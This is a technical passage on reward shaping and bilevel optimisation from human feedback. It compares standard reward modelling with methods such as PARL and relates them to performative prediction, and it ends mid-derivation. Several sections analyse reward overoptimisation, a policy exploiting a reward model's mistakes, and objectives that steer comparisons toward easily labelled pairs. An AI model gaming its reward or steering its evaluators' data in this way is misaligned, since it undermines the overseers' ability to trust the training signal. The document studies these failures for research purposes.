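# Shaping rewards from human feedback by bilevel optimisation, and how it compares with standard reward modelling

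## Background: reward models, reward shaping and two-level problems

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. For many tasks, such as giving helpful answers or driving considerately, nobody can write down a formula for the reward. An agent trained on a rough substitute may learn to score well on it without doing the intended task well.

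Designers of such agents can get round the difficulty in two ways. The usual way is reward modelling, in which they collect human judgements of behaviour, fit a function that predicts those judgements, and train the agent on that function. The other way is to treat the reward as an incentive. Designers work out how the agent will behave after training on a given reward, and choose the reward that leads to the best behaviour. This is a bilevel problem because one optimisation problem (the agent's training) sits inside another (the designer's choice of reward). The two approaches can lead designers to change the same reward in opposite ways.

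### The agent and its best response

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and the environment moves to a new state whose probability depends only on $s$ and $a$. In a maze, the state is the agent's position and the actions are the directions it can move in. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a|s)$ of each action in each state.

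Later rewards count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward a hundred steps off counts for about 37% of its face value. The value of a state under a policy is the discounted total that the agent can expect from there on:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big]$$

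The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same total when the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows the policy. In every state, an optimal policy takes an action with the highest Q-value.

An agent of this kind is awkward to steer. It takes the better action with certainty however thin the margin, so a small change in the reward usually does nothing and occasionally flips the behaviour outright, and where two actions tie there are many optimal policies. Much of the work on bilevel reward design therefore adds a bonus for randomness. At each step the agent also collects $\tau H$, where $H = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)$ is the entropy of its choice and the temperature $\tau$ sets the size of the bonus. The best response to a given reward is then a softmax of the optimal Q-values, which here include the entropy bonuses of later steps:

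$$\pi^*(a|s) = \frac{\exp(Q^*(s,a)/\tau)}{\sum_{b}\exp(Q^*(s,b)/\tau)}$$

An agent choosing between two actions worth 0 and 1 picks the better one 88% of the time at temperature 0.5, only 55% of the time at temperature 5, and almost always at temperature 0.1. *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues, 2024) relies on two properties of this best response: there is exactly one for each reward, and it changes smoothly as the reward changes. Uniqueness matters because the designer's problem would otherwise be ambiguous, with the outcome depending on how the agent breaks ties. Smoothness gives the designer a derivative to follow. The drawback is that the agent still sometimes picks the worse action at any temperature above zero, though the regularised problem approaches the ordinary one as the temperature falls to zero.

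### Standard reward modelling

Reward modelling for an agent like this has three steps.

First, people compare pairs of behaviours and say only which of the two is better. In a control task, each behaviour is a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. For a language model, it is usually a response to a prompt. People find comparisons easier to give than scores, and they don't have to agree on a scale.

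In the second step the designer fits a reward model $r_\phi$, a function with adjustable parameters $\phi$, to the comparisons. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. Write $R_\phi(A)$ for the total score of behaviour $A$, which for a trajectory is the discounted sum of $r_\phi$ along it. The model's probability that a judge prefers $A$ to $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_\phi(A)}}{e^{R_\phi(A)}+e^{R_\phi(B)}} = \sigma\big(R_\phi(A)-R_\phi(B)\big)$$

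where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Fitting means making the observed choices as probable as possible, that is, minimising

$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(R_\phi(\text{preferred})-R_\phi(\text{rejected})\big)\big]$$

Suppose the current model scores one answer 2 and another 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a judge prefers the first is 0.73. The loss on that comparison is 0.31 if the judge prefers the first answer and 1.31 if the judge prefers the second, so the less expected verdict changes the parameters more. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so 102 and 101 would fit this comparison equally well, and the data cannot determine the zero point of the scale.

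The third step trains the policy on the fitted scores, with a penalty for drifting from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[R_\phi\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only near the behaviour that people compared. A policy that raises the score far enough will find poor responses that the model scores highly, a problem called reward overoptimisation. With the penalty, the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(R_\phi/\beta)$. For example, if the reference gives two responses probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the model scores them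 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5, the trained policy gives the second response a probability of 0.45. Without the penalty, it would give that response a probability of 1. When the reference is uniform, the formula reduces to the softmax above, with $\beta$ as the temperature. The mathematics of the entropy-regularised agent therefore carries over to the agent in the standard pipeline, and vice versa, with small changes.

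Information in this pipeline flows one way, from judgements to reward model to policy. The loss in the second step measures how well a reward predicts existing comparisons, and does not depend on what the agent will do after training on that reward. A designer can collect new comparisons from the new policy and fit the reward model again, and many do, but the data are still fixed during each fit. Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, trace preference-based training to work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017, and present a bilevel version in which the comparisons come from the policy that the reward produces.

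### Reward shaping

Sometimes the designer can write down a correct reward, but the agent learns too slowly from it. For example, a robot rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may wander for a long time before it receives any reward. Reward shaping adds a term to the reward to speed up learning. The agent trains on $r' = r + F$, where $r$ is the original reward and $F$ is the term the designer adds.

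Obvious choices of extra reward can easily teach the wrong behaviour. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give the example of a bicycle on a row of positions that loses 1 point per move and gains 100 at the goal on the right. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move to the right. A move right now earns 2 points and a move left costs 1, so each round trip gains a point. With no discounting and no time limit, the rider can earn more by going back and forth than by reaching the goal. Klassen also describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

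The repair is to charge for backward moves exactly what forward moves pay. Give every state a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number for how promising it is, and pay the agent the change in potential:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row, a move right still earns an extra 3 points, but a move left now loses an extra 3, so a round trip loses 2 points, as it did before shaping. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that whenever $F$ has the potential-based form, the shaped and original rewards have the same optimal policies. They also proved that no other form of $F$ is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy when the designer knows nothing about the environment's transitions and rewards.

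The sufficiency half has a short proof. In the sum of the discounted shaping terms along any trajectory, each $\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})$ cancels against the next step's $-\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})$. This leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the starting state. So $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. This shift is the same for every action in a state, so the ranking of the actions doesn't change. (When $\gamma = 1$, the final state needs separate treatment.) The softmax agent's policy doesn't change either, because subtracting the same number from all the Q-values in a state doesn't affect a softmax.

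Potential-based shaping can change how fast an agent learns. If the designer could set $\Phi$ equal to the optimal value function, the shaped problem would have value zero everywhere and the agent could choose its actions by looking only at the immediate reward, so a good potential is a good guess at the value function. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* showed that a learner with these shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose Q-values start at the potential. This kind of shaping is safe because it doesn't affect how a fully trained agent behaves, but for the same reason it is no use to a designer who wants to change that behaviour.

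A looser approach allows any shaping term and judges it by its results. *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) addresses the difficulty people have in turning knowledge into numerical rewards. Someone training an agent to play the shooting game Doom knows that picking up objects is good and losing health is bad, but not how many points each should carry, and so ends up trying many versions. The method keeps the hand-made shaping term $f$ and multiplies it by a learned weight $z_\phi(s,a)$, so that the agent trains on $r + z_\phi f$. It adjusts the weights to maximise the true reward $r$ that the resulting policy earns. A useless shaping term can end up with a weight near zero, and a harmful one can have its sign reversed. The method gives up the potential-based guarantee and relies instead on optimisation over the agent's behaviour.

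### The bilevel problem and the hypergradient

That optimisation has a general form. Let $x$ stand for the parameters of the reward, $J(x,\pi)$ for what the agent maximises, and $f(x,\pi)$ for what the designer cares about. The designer's problem is

$$\max_x\; F(x) = f\big(x,\pi^*(x)\big)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \pi^*(x) = \arg\max_\pi J(x,\pi)$$

The choice of $x$ is the outer problem and the choice of $\pi$ the inner problem. The designer never sets the policy. The only lever is $x$, and it acts on $F$ along two routes: directly, for instance because bonuses cost money, and through the change it causes in the agent's best response. The hypergradient is the derivative that counts both:

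$$\frac{dF}{dx} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\frac{\partial f}{\partial \pi}\,\frac{d\pi^*}{dx}}_{\text{influence}}$$

The second part, the influence term, multiplies how much the designer cares about each change in behaviour by the size of that change.

A single decision is enough to see it at work. An agent has two actions, worth 0 and 1 to it, and a temperature of 0.5. The designer would like the agent to take the first action, the one worth nothing to the agent, and values it at 1. To encourage it the designer adds a bonus of $x$ to that action's reward, at a cost of 0.2 per unit of $x$. (The cost is for setting the bonus, whichever action the agent then takes.) If $p(x)$ is the probability of the first action, the designer's objective is

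$$F(x) = p(x) - 0.2x,\qquad p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{(1-x)/0.5}}$$

At $x = 1$ both actions are worth 1 to the agent, so it picks each half the time. The direct derivative is −0.2, because the designer's objective subtracts 0.2 per unit of bonus. The influence term is the slope of the softmax, $p(1-p)/\tau = 0.25/0.5 = 0.5$, times the designer's value of 1 for the action that earns the bonus, which gives +0.5. The hypergradient is the sum of the two, +0.3, so the designer should raise the bonus. Raising it to 1.1 does increase that action's probability from 0.50 to about 0.55 and the designer's objective from 0.300 to about 0.330.

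The direct derivative alone has the wrong sign, so a designer who followed it would reduce the bonus to zero, where the agent takes the desired action 12% of the time and the objective is 0.12. Following the hypergradient instead leads to a bonus of about 2.03, where the agent takes the desired action 89% of the time and the objective is 0.48.

The slope in this example is a special case of a formula that Yang and colleagues derive for problems with many states. An action's probability changes at a rate equal to its current probability divided by the temperature, times the difference between the rate at which the action's value rises and the rate at which the state's value rises. In the example, the bonus raises the first action's value one for one and the state's value by half as much, since the agent collects the bonus half the time, so the formula gives $0.5 \times (1-0.5)/0.5 = 0.5$ again.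 With many states, the hard part is working out how the state values change, because a bonus in one state changes the value of going there from every other state.

Even a correct hypergradient describes the objective only locally. If the temperature in the example is lowered to 0.1 and the bonus starts at zero, the agent takes the desired action about once in 22,000 decisions. A slightly larger bonus barely changes that, and the hypergradient is −0.20. A designer following it would stay at zero, although a bonus of about 1.39 would bring the objective to 0.70. Entropy makes the agent's behaviour change smoothly with the bonus, but the change is strong only where the agent is already nearly indifferent between actions. For this reason, convergence guarantees in this field, including the one that Thoma and colleagues prove, usually cover only reaching a point where the hypergradient is zero,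 which need not be the best point.

In the same formula, the second step of standard reward modelling has only the direct term, because once the comparisons have been collected the loss depends only on the reward parameters. In potential-based shaping, the parameters of $\Phi$ do not change the best response, so the influence term is exactly zero. A bilevel method is worth the extra computation only where the influence term is large enough to matter and the designer can estimate it.

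### Where the idea came from

The study of two-level problems began in economics with the Stackelberg game, named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. A leader moves first, and one or more followers then choose their best responses. The leader does well by working out those responses before moving. Much of the bilevel literature still uses the terms "leader" and "follower", which here correspond to the designer and the agent.

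Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, extended the idea to sequential decisions. In their setting, an interested party can add incentives to states of the world but cannot force the agent to do anything, as when a teacher hands out gold stars or a shop offers discounts. The incentives must be non-negative, since punishments are not allowed, and their expected total must stay within a budget. The agent plans for its own reward plus the incentive. Zhang and Parkes proved that finding the best incentives is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time. The proof turns the problem of packing a knapsack into a teaching problem. Each item has a weight that the agent dislikes carrying and a value to the interested party. An incentive equal to the weight is enough to get the agent to take the item,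 and the budget is the knapsack's capacity.

The difficulty lies in choosing which behaviour to encourage. *Policy teaching through reward function learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) showed that when the interested party has already chosen a specific policy and knows the agent's reward, the incentives can be found with a linear program, which computers solve routinely. Both papers also treat the case where the agent's reward is unknown, and infer it from how the agent responds to incentives. Economists had studied incentives long before in principal-agent theory, but mostly in simpler settings where the main concern was hidden actions and the principal already knew the agent's preferences.

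A second line of work began with the question of why animals find certain things rewarding. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguished between the reward an agent learns from and its fitness, which measures how well its life went by the standard of an outside observer or of evolution. The optimal reward function is the one that leads the learning agent to the highest expected fitness. In one experiment, a simulated animal lived for 75,000 steps in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness rose by one for every step on which the animal was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty animal could not eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one penalised being hungry and thirsty (−0.05) more than being only hungry (−0.01), and every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalised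 thirst in this way. The penalty also had to be about the right size, because an animal with too strong an aversion to thirst neglected its food.

*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer treatment by Singh, Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg, set out the definition as two nested searches. The agent searches for a good policy during its lifetime, and an outer search looks for the reward that leads to the highest fitness over such lifetimes. Because the fitness-based reward is one of the candidates, the best reward can never do worse than it. In their main experiment, the agent had to open boxes to get food, and in one version there was no food for the first 10,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions rewarded opening boxes for its own sake, so an agent trained on it learned to open them while they were empty and could get the food once it appeared.

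A designer has nothing to gain from giving an agent a goal other than the designer's own if the designer can write that goal down, the agent has no interests of its own and it optimises perfectly. Policy teaching deals with agents that have their own interests, and the optimal reward problem deals with agents that optimise imperfectly. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, illustrated the effect of imperfect optimisation with a simulated bird that hunted worms by planning a fixed number of steps ahead. When the bird planned only four steps ahead, it caught more worms with an adjusted reward than with the designer's own, because the adjustment made up for its limited planning. The adjusted reward gave no advantage to a bird that planned six steps ahead.

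How Sorg and colleagues found the adjustment matters more for what followed. The earlier experiments had tried thousands of reward functions one after another, whereas Sorg and colleagues used gradient ascent. They computed the gradient by multiplying the derivative of the designer's return with respect to the agent's policy by the derivative of the policy with respect to the reward parameters. This product is the influence term. The first derivative was standard, but the second required them to differentiate through the agent's planning procedure, which they could do because they had built the agent themselves.

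## Stating the designer's problem and the agent's problem

Before choosing an algorithm, a designer has to decide which parts of the agent's situation to change, how to score the trained agent, and whether the reward or the policy is set first. An optimiser solves the problem as the designer states it, so a better optimiser won't correct a mistake in these decisions.

Most work on shaping changes only the reward, but Thoma and colleagues also let the designer change where the agent starts and how the environment moves from state to state. In their tax example, a value-added tax changes how much a household gets out of its spending, which is part of its reward, while an income tax changes how fast its wealth grows, which is part of the environment. They also allow for many agents with different preferences, in which case the designer sets one tax rate for everybody and scores the average result.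 The formulas below assume a single agent and a designer who controls only the reward, through its parameters $x$.

### Three designs

Suppose the designer has a task reward $\bar r$ that is correct but rarely pays out, such as a point for winning a game. The agent trains on a shaped reward $r_x$, and the designer scores the resulting policy by the task reward:

$$\max_x\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*(x)}\Big[\sum_t \bar\gamma^{\,t}\,\bar r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{where}\quad \pi^*(x)=\arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_x(s_t,a_t)+\tau H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\big)\Big]$$

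Hu and colleagues' learned shaping weights are an example of this. In Yang and colleagues' version, the two levels share only their states and actions. The designer's level can have its own transitions, discount factor and temperature, so a designer could train the agent in a simulator that needs little compute and score it in a more realistic one. Because $x$ affects the designer's objective only through the policy, the direct derivative is zero and the hypergradient is just the influence term. This design fits whenever the designer would be happy for the agent to maximise $\bar r$ and the only problem is that the agent learns too slowly from it.

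The second design uses human comparisons instead of a task reward. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *PARL*, proposed scoring the reward by how well it predicts those comparisons, with the compared behaviours coming from the agent that the reward produces:

$$\max_x\; \mathbb{E}_{A,B\sim\pi^*(x)}\big[\,y\log P_x(A\succ B)+(1-y)\log P_x(B\succ A)\,\big]$$

Here $y$ is 1 if the judge prefers $A$ and 0 otherwise, $P_x$ is the Bradley-Terry probability under the reward $r_x$, and $\pi^*(x)$ is again the best response to $r_x$. Apart from its sign, the quantity in brackets is the loss of ordinary reward modelling. But the pairs $A,B$, which appear in the subscript under the expectation, now change with $x$ instead of staying fixed during each fit. PARL's outer objective can also include a regulariser $Z(x)$ that depends only on the reward parameters. PARL is meant for tasks where comparisons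 are the only evidence and the designer can keep collecting new ones as the agent changes.

In the third design the agent has a reward $r$ of its own, which the designer cannot overwrite, and the designer pays for any bonus $b_x$ out of the designer's own objective:

$$\max_x\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*(x)}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(\bar r(s_t,a_t)-b_x(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]\quad\text{where}\quad \pi^*(x)=\arg\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)+b_x(s_t,a_t)+\tau H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\big)\Big]$$

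A negative $b_x$ is a penalty, such as a fine that the designer collects. This form suits contractors, customers or another company's software. In the contract problem that Thoma and colleagues describe, the principal cannot see the agent's actions, only the states that follow, so the payment has to depend on the change of state.

How the designer accounts for the payments can greatly change the best bonus. Suppose the designer values the desired action at 1, and the agent is the earlier one with a temperature of 0.5, which values the desired action at 0 and the alternative at 1. If the designer pays the full bonus each time the agent earns it, the objective is $p(x)(1-x)$. The best bonus is then about 0.36, the agent takes the desired action only 22% of the time, and the designer nets 0.14. If the bonus is only points in a simulator and costs nothing, the designer should raise it without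 limit. Thoma and colleagues also state a version in which a principal designs non-negative bonuses for a population of agents. The principal's objective in that version leaves out the payments, which is reasonable if the bonuses are points but a serious omission if they are money.

### When the policy moves first

In all three designs the designer moves first and the agent responds. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which fits a reward model to human judgements and trains a policy on it, is usually described the same way. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats the designer, who chooses the reward model and the weight of the KL penalty, as the leader and the policy optimiser as the follower. On that account, an agent that games its reward is a follower exploiting the leader's badly specified commitment, a familiar problem in economics.

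The same training loop can also be read the other way round. If the designer keeps refitting the reward model to comparisons of the policy's latest output, the policy determines the data and the reward model responds to it. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, write this as

$$\max_\theta\; J\big(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \phi^*(\theta)=\arg\min_\phi L(\theta,\phi)$$

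where $\theta$ are the parameters of the policy, $\phi$ those of the reward model, $J$ is the policy's expected score minus its KL penalty, and $L$ is the reward model's loss on data from that policy. The policy's full gradient again has two parts:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta}+\underbrace{\frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}}_{\text{steering}}$$

Ordinary policy training uses only the first part and treats the reward model as fixed. The steering term accounts for how the policy's current output affects the retrained reward model. Gauthier and colleagues argue that leaving this term out lets the policy exploit the reward model's mistakes. According to the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), an earlier method, STA-RLHF, has the same order of moves.

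Which order describes a given system depends mostly on whether the reward model or the agent finishes training before the other is updated. Gauthier and colleagues justify their order by supposing that the reward model trains close to convergence between policy updates. PARL needs the opposite, an agent that trains close to convergence between reward updates. Neither order fits well if the two take small steps in turn.

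The reversed problem also has a different objective, because its leader maximises the fitted reward model's score, which is only an estimate of what people want. A designer who can change only the policy's training procedure may have no better option, but one with a trusted task reward should remain the leader.

### Is preference likelihood the right objective?

Chakraborty and colleagues say that the usual procedure learns the reward from an incorrect objective because it ignores how the data depend on the policy. In their experiments on simulated robots, accounting for this dependence cut the number of samples needed to solve a task by up to 63%. Those results show that the method can learn quickly, but the claim that their preference objective is the correct one needs a separate argument.

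It matters which behaviours are compared. If no setting of the reward model can match human preferences everywhere, the model must be wrong somewhere, and the data determine where. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) proves that when the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores cannot reproduce the true preferences, those scores depend on the distribution of the compared behaviours. A designer should therefore want comparisons of the agent's current behaviour rather than its behaviour before training.

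Repeated retraining already provides them without a hypergradient. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of retraining on a 410-million-parameter language model, using a much larger reward model in place of human judges. Overoptimisation tended to fall from round to round, and pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked far better than the other ways of combining them. For most methods, the gains shrank after three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained at the end.

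PARL goes beyond retraining in one respect. It credits a reward for changing which comparisons come up. To see whether a designer should want that, take a single pair of behaviours, and let $q$ be the probability that a judge prefers the first and $m$ the reward model's estimate of it. The expected log-likelihood of the label splits into two parts:

$$q\log m+(1-q)\log(1-m) = -H(q)-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

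The KL term is the model's error on this pair. The other term, $H(q)=-q\log q-(1-q)\log(1-q)$, is the entropy of the label, which measures how much judges disagree. It is 0.693 when they split evenly, 0.365 when 88% prefer the same behaviour, and zero when they are unanimous. No reward model can remove it, because it depends only on the judges and the pair.

With a fixed set of pairs, the average label entropy is constant, so the designer can improve the fit only by reducing the model's error. In PARL's objective, the pairs come from $\pi^*(x)$, so the designer can also improve the fit by getting the agent to produce pairs that are easy to label, whether or not they contain better behaviour.

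This incentive exists even when the reward is exactly right. If $r_x$ reproduces every human preference probability, the model's error is zero and so is its derivative. The hypergradient then consists only of the effect of $x$ on label entropy. Unless that effect is also zero, a designer who follows the hypergradient will move away from the correct reward. In PARL's gradient, the effect comes from a term that raises the probability of behaviour whose labels the model predicts better than average.

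### A case with two behaviours

A small example shows the size of the effect (the calculation does not come from any of the papers named here). Behaviour A has a true score of 2 and behaviour B a true score of 0, so judges who compare the two prefer A with probability $\sigma(2)=0.88$. The agent has a temperature of 1 and no reward of its own. If the reward model scores A higher than B by $g$, the agent picks A with probability $p=\sigma(g)$. Both items in each comparison are drawn independently from this policy, and there is no regulariser.

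With probability $2p(1-p)$ the two draws differ. Otherwise the judge is comparing a behaviour with itself, so the label is a coin toss and costs $\log 2=0.693$ whatever the reward model predicts. The designer's expected loss, which is minus PARL's objective, is

$$\mathcal{L}(g)=\big[1-2p(1-p)\big]\log 2+2p(1-p)\big[-\sigma(2)\log\sigma(g)-\sigma(-2)\log\sigma(-g)\big]$$

An ordinary fit holds the share of differing pairs fixed and minimises only the last bracket, which is smallest at $g=2$. In the full bilevel problem, that share changes with $g$, and the objective is smallest at $g \approx 1.08$.

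| | Ordinary fit | Full bilevel optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between A and B in the reward model | 2 | 1.08 |
| Agent picks A | 88% | 75% |
| Comparisons in which the two draws differ | 21% | 38% |
| Average label entropy | 0.624 | 0.569 |
| Average model error | 0 | 0.021 |
| Loss | 0.624 | 0.590 |

Narrowing the gap makes the agent more random, so judges see fewer pairs that they label at random. The reward model is now wrong about how much better A is, but this error raises the loss by less than the drop in label entropy lowers it. At $g=2$ the direct derivative of the loss is zero and the influence term is about +0.052, so following the hypergradient immediately reduces the gap. As a result, the agent's average true score falls from 1.76 to 1.49.

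The effect can persist even if the designer discards pairs that compare a behaviour with itself, which a defender of PARL could call unrealistic. With only A and B, discarding those pairs leaves one comparison, and the best gap is 2 again. But the effect returns if there is a third behaviour, C, whose true score is also 0. Judges comparing B with C can only guess, so the designer gains by exaggerating A's lead to make that pair rarer. The best gap is now about 2.18, and the agent does slightly better, picking A 82% of the time instead of 79%. The loss falls only from 0.386 to 0.384. The bias can therefore be small, and it can push the agent towards good or bad behaviour depending on which pairs are easy to label.

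Another possible defence is that a more random agent gives the designer more informative comparisons. This holds with two behaviours, where the share of differing pairs nearly doubles, but with three behaviours the same objective makes the agent less random. A designer who wants exploration would do better to reward it explicitly than to rely on this side effect.

In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, the reward model that was worse at predicting preferences produced the better agent. On the Atari game BeamRider, they compared their method, which follows the full hypergradient of the preference loss, with the alternating procedure of Christiano and colleagues, which fits the reward model and trains the policy in turn. The alternating procedure's reward model predicted about 85% of preferences correctly. The hypergradient method's reward model predicted about 54%, barely better than guessing,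 yet its agent scored about 8,460 points against 6,125, averaged over five runs with a wide spread. Yang and colleagues attribute the better play to the influence term, which they say explores for rewards that lead to better policies. Since the agent's advantage did not come from more accurate preference prediction, the result supports the method more than the objective. Label entropy alone does not explain such low accuracy, because in the two-behaviour case the bilevel reward still ranks A above B.

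### Learning and steering

The same difficulty arises wherever a predictor can affect what it predicts. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender system scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. The system can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its audience, for instance by driving away users whose tastes are hard to predict. This is close to the problem with PARL's objective, in which the reward changes which pairs the judge sees but not how the judge would answer any given pair.

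Krueger and colleagues built a small test of whether a learning algorithm takes the second route. The learner predicts two random numbers with mean zero, so the correct prediction for both is zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable on the next step, which reduces future loss. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent did not exploit this, but they often did when an outer loop copied the most successful learners and replaced the worst. A bilevel method always has an outer loop, and its hypergradient measures how much the designer could gain this way.

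The theory of performative prediction gives the problem a general form. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose deployment changes the data they are tested on. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) splits the change in such a model's loss into learning (predicting the present data better) and steering (moving to data that are easier to predict). In the two-behaviour case, the reward with a gap of 1.08 has a loss 0.012 higher on the ordinary fit's comparisons. Changing the comparisons then lowers the loss by 0.046, so all of the improvement comes from steering. *Performative Power* (2022) describes a firm steering its customers towards behaviour that it can predict more easily.

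A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that other model's deployment would produce. Retraining reaches a stable model if it converges, while the solution to PARL's objective is an optimal one. In the two-behaviour case, the gap of 2 is stable and the gap of 1.08 is optimal.

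Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) argue for optimality in *Outside the Echo Chamber* because a stable model's loss after deployment can be far from optimal. That is a good reason when the decision maker bears the loss. A lender whose loss is unpaid debt should care about the total, regardless of how it is reduced. But the label loss is useful to a reward designer only as a sign that the reward matches what people want, and lowering it by changing the questions makes it a less reliable sign.

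Forecasting gives a close parallel. A proper scoring rule, such as the log-likelihood, gives a forecaster the highest expected score for reporting honest beliefs, provided the forecast cannot affect the outcome. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) proved in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that when the forecast can affect the outcome, the report with the highest expected score is generally not accurate. They worry in particular about forecasters who bring about more predictable outcomes. Performatively stable forecasts, by contrast, match the beliefs that the forecaster holds once the forecast is out. The parallel favours stability for reward models too, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. The data at a stable point give no reason to change the model, even if a much better one exists. For example, if an agent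 never tries some good behaviour, it won't generate the comparisons that would reveal it.

### Remedies

The most thorough remedy is to score the agent by its return on a trusted task reward, as in the first design. In the two-behaviour case, if the designer uses the true scores and the outer objective has the same entropy bonus as the agent's, the best gap is 2. Without the bonus in the outer objective, every increase in the gap makes the agent pick A more often, so the designer also needs to limit the size of the reward. The drawback is that people usually turn to comparisons because they have no trusted reward. Scoring the agent by a second reward model fitted to separate comparisons avoids the problem with label entropy, but the designer then relies on that model being accurate for whatever behaviour the agent learns.

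A designer who has only comparisons can use ordinary retraining. In the two-behaviour case, this gives a gap of 2 after a single fit, because the best prediction for A against B does not depend on how often the pair appears. Retraining also drops the influence term, which was the reason for using a bilevel method.

The pairwise version of Gauthier and colleagues' reversed problem is a compromise that fixes only one side of each comparison, drawing one response from the current policy and the other from a fixed reference policy. In the two-behaviour case, if the reference picks A and B equally often, half of all pairs differ whatever the agent does. The designer therefore cannot change the label entropy, and the best gap is 2. If the reference instead picks B 90% of the time, pairs differ more often when the agent picks A, and the best gap rises to about 2.28. A fixed reference policy thus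 reduces the incentive, by an amount that depends on the reference, but does not always remove it.

The regulariser in PARL's outer objective can also help, but only if it widens the gap. The common penalty on large rewards would shrink the gap further below 1.08. A penalty of $0.125\,(g-2)^2$, which pulls the reward towards the ordinary fit, brings the best gap back to about 1.8, but to use it the designer must already have the ordinary fit and trust it more than the bilevel answer.

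Remedies from the neighbouring fields transfer less well. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs scoring rules that remove a forecaster's incentive to manipulate a yes-or-no outcome. Preference labels are also binary, but those rules deal with forecasts that change the answer to a given question, whereas a reward changes which questions come up. Krueger and colleagues moved their learners between copies of the environment so that a learner would not benefit from making its own data easier to predict. This worked in their small tests but failed in their simulation of a recommender system.

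## Differentiating through the agent's training

A designer who trains the agent in-house can read its parameters and differentiate its training objective, which is enough to calculate the influence term in either of two ways. Implicit differentiation assumes that training has finished and uses only the condition that holds at the end. Unrolling records the agent's updates and differentiates through them one by one.

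### Implicit differentiation

Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's $n$ parameters, so that the agent's objective becomes $J(x,\theta)$ and the designer's $f(x,\theta)$. At the best response $\theta^*(x)$, no small change in the parameters improves the agent's objective, so its gradient is zero:

$$\nabla_\theta J\big(x,\theta^*(x)\big)=0$$

This holds for every $x$, so the left side stays at zero as $x$ changes, and its derivative with respect to $x$ is zero as well. A change in $x$ affects the gradient directly and also by moving the best response:

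$$\underbrace{\nabla^2_{\theta x}J}_{M}+\underbrace{\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}J}_{H}\,\frac{d\theta^*}{dx}=0$$

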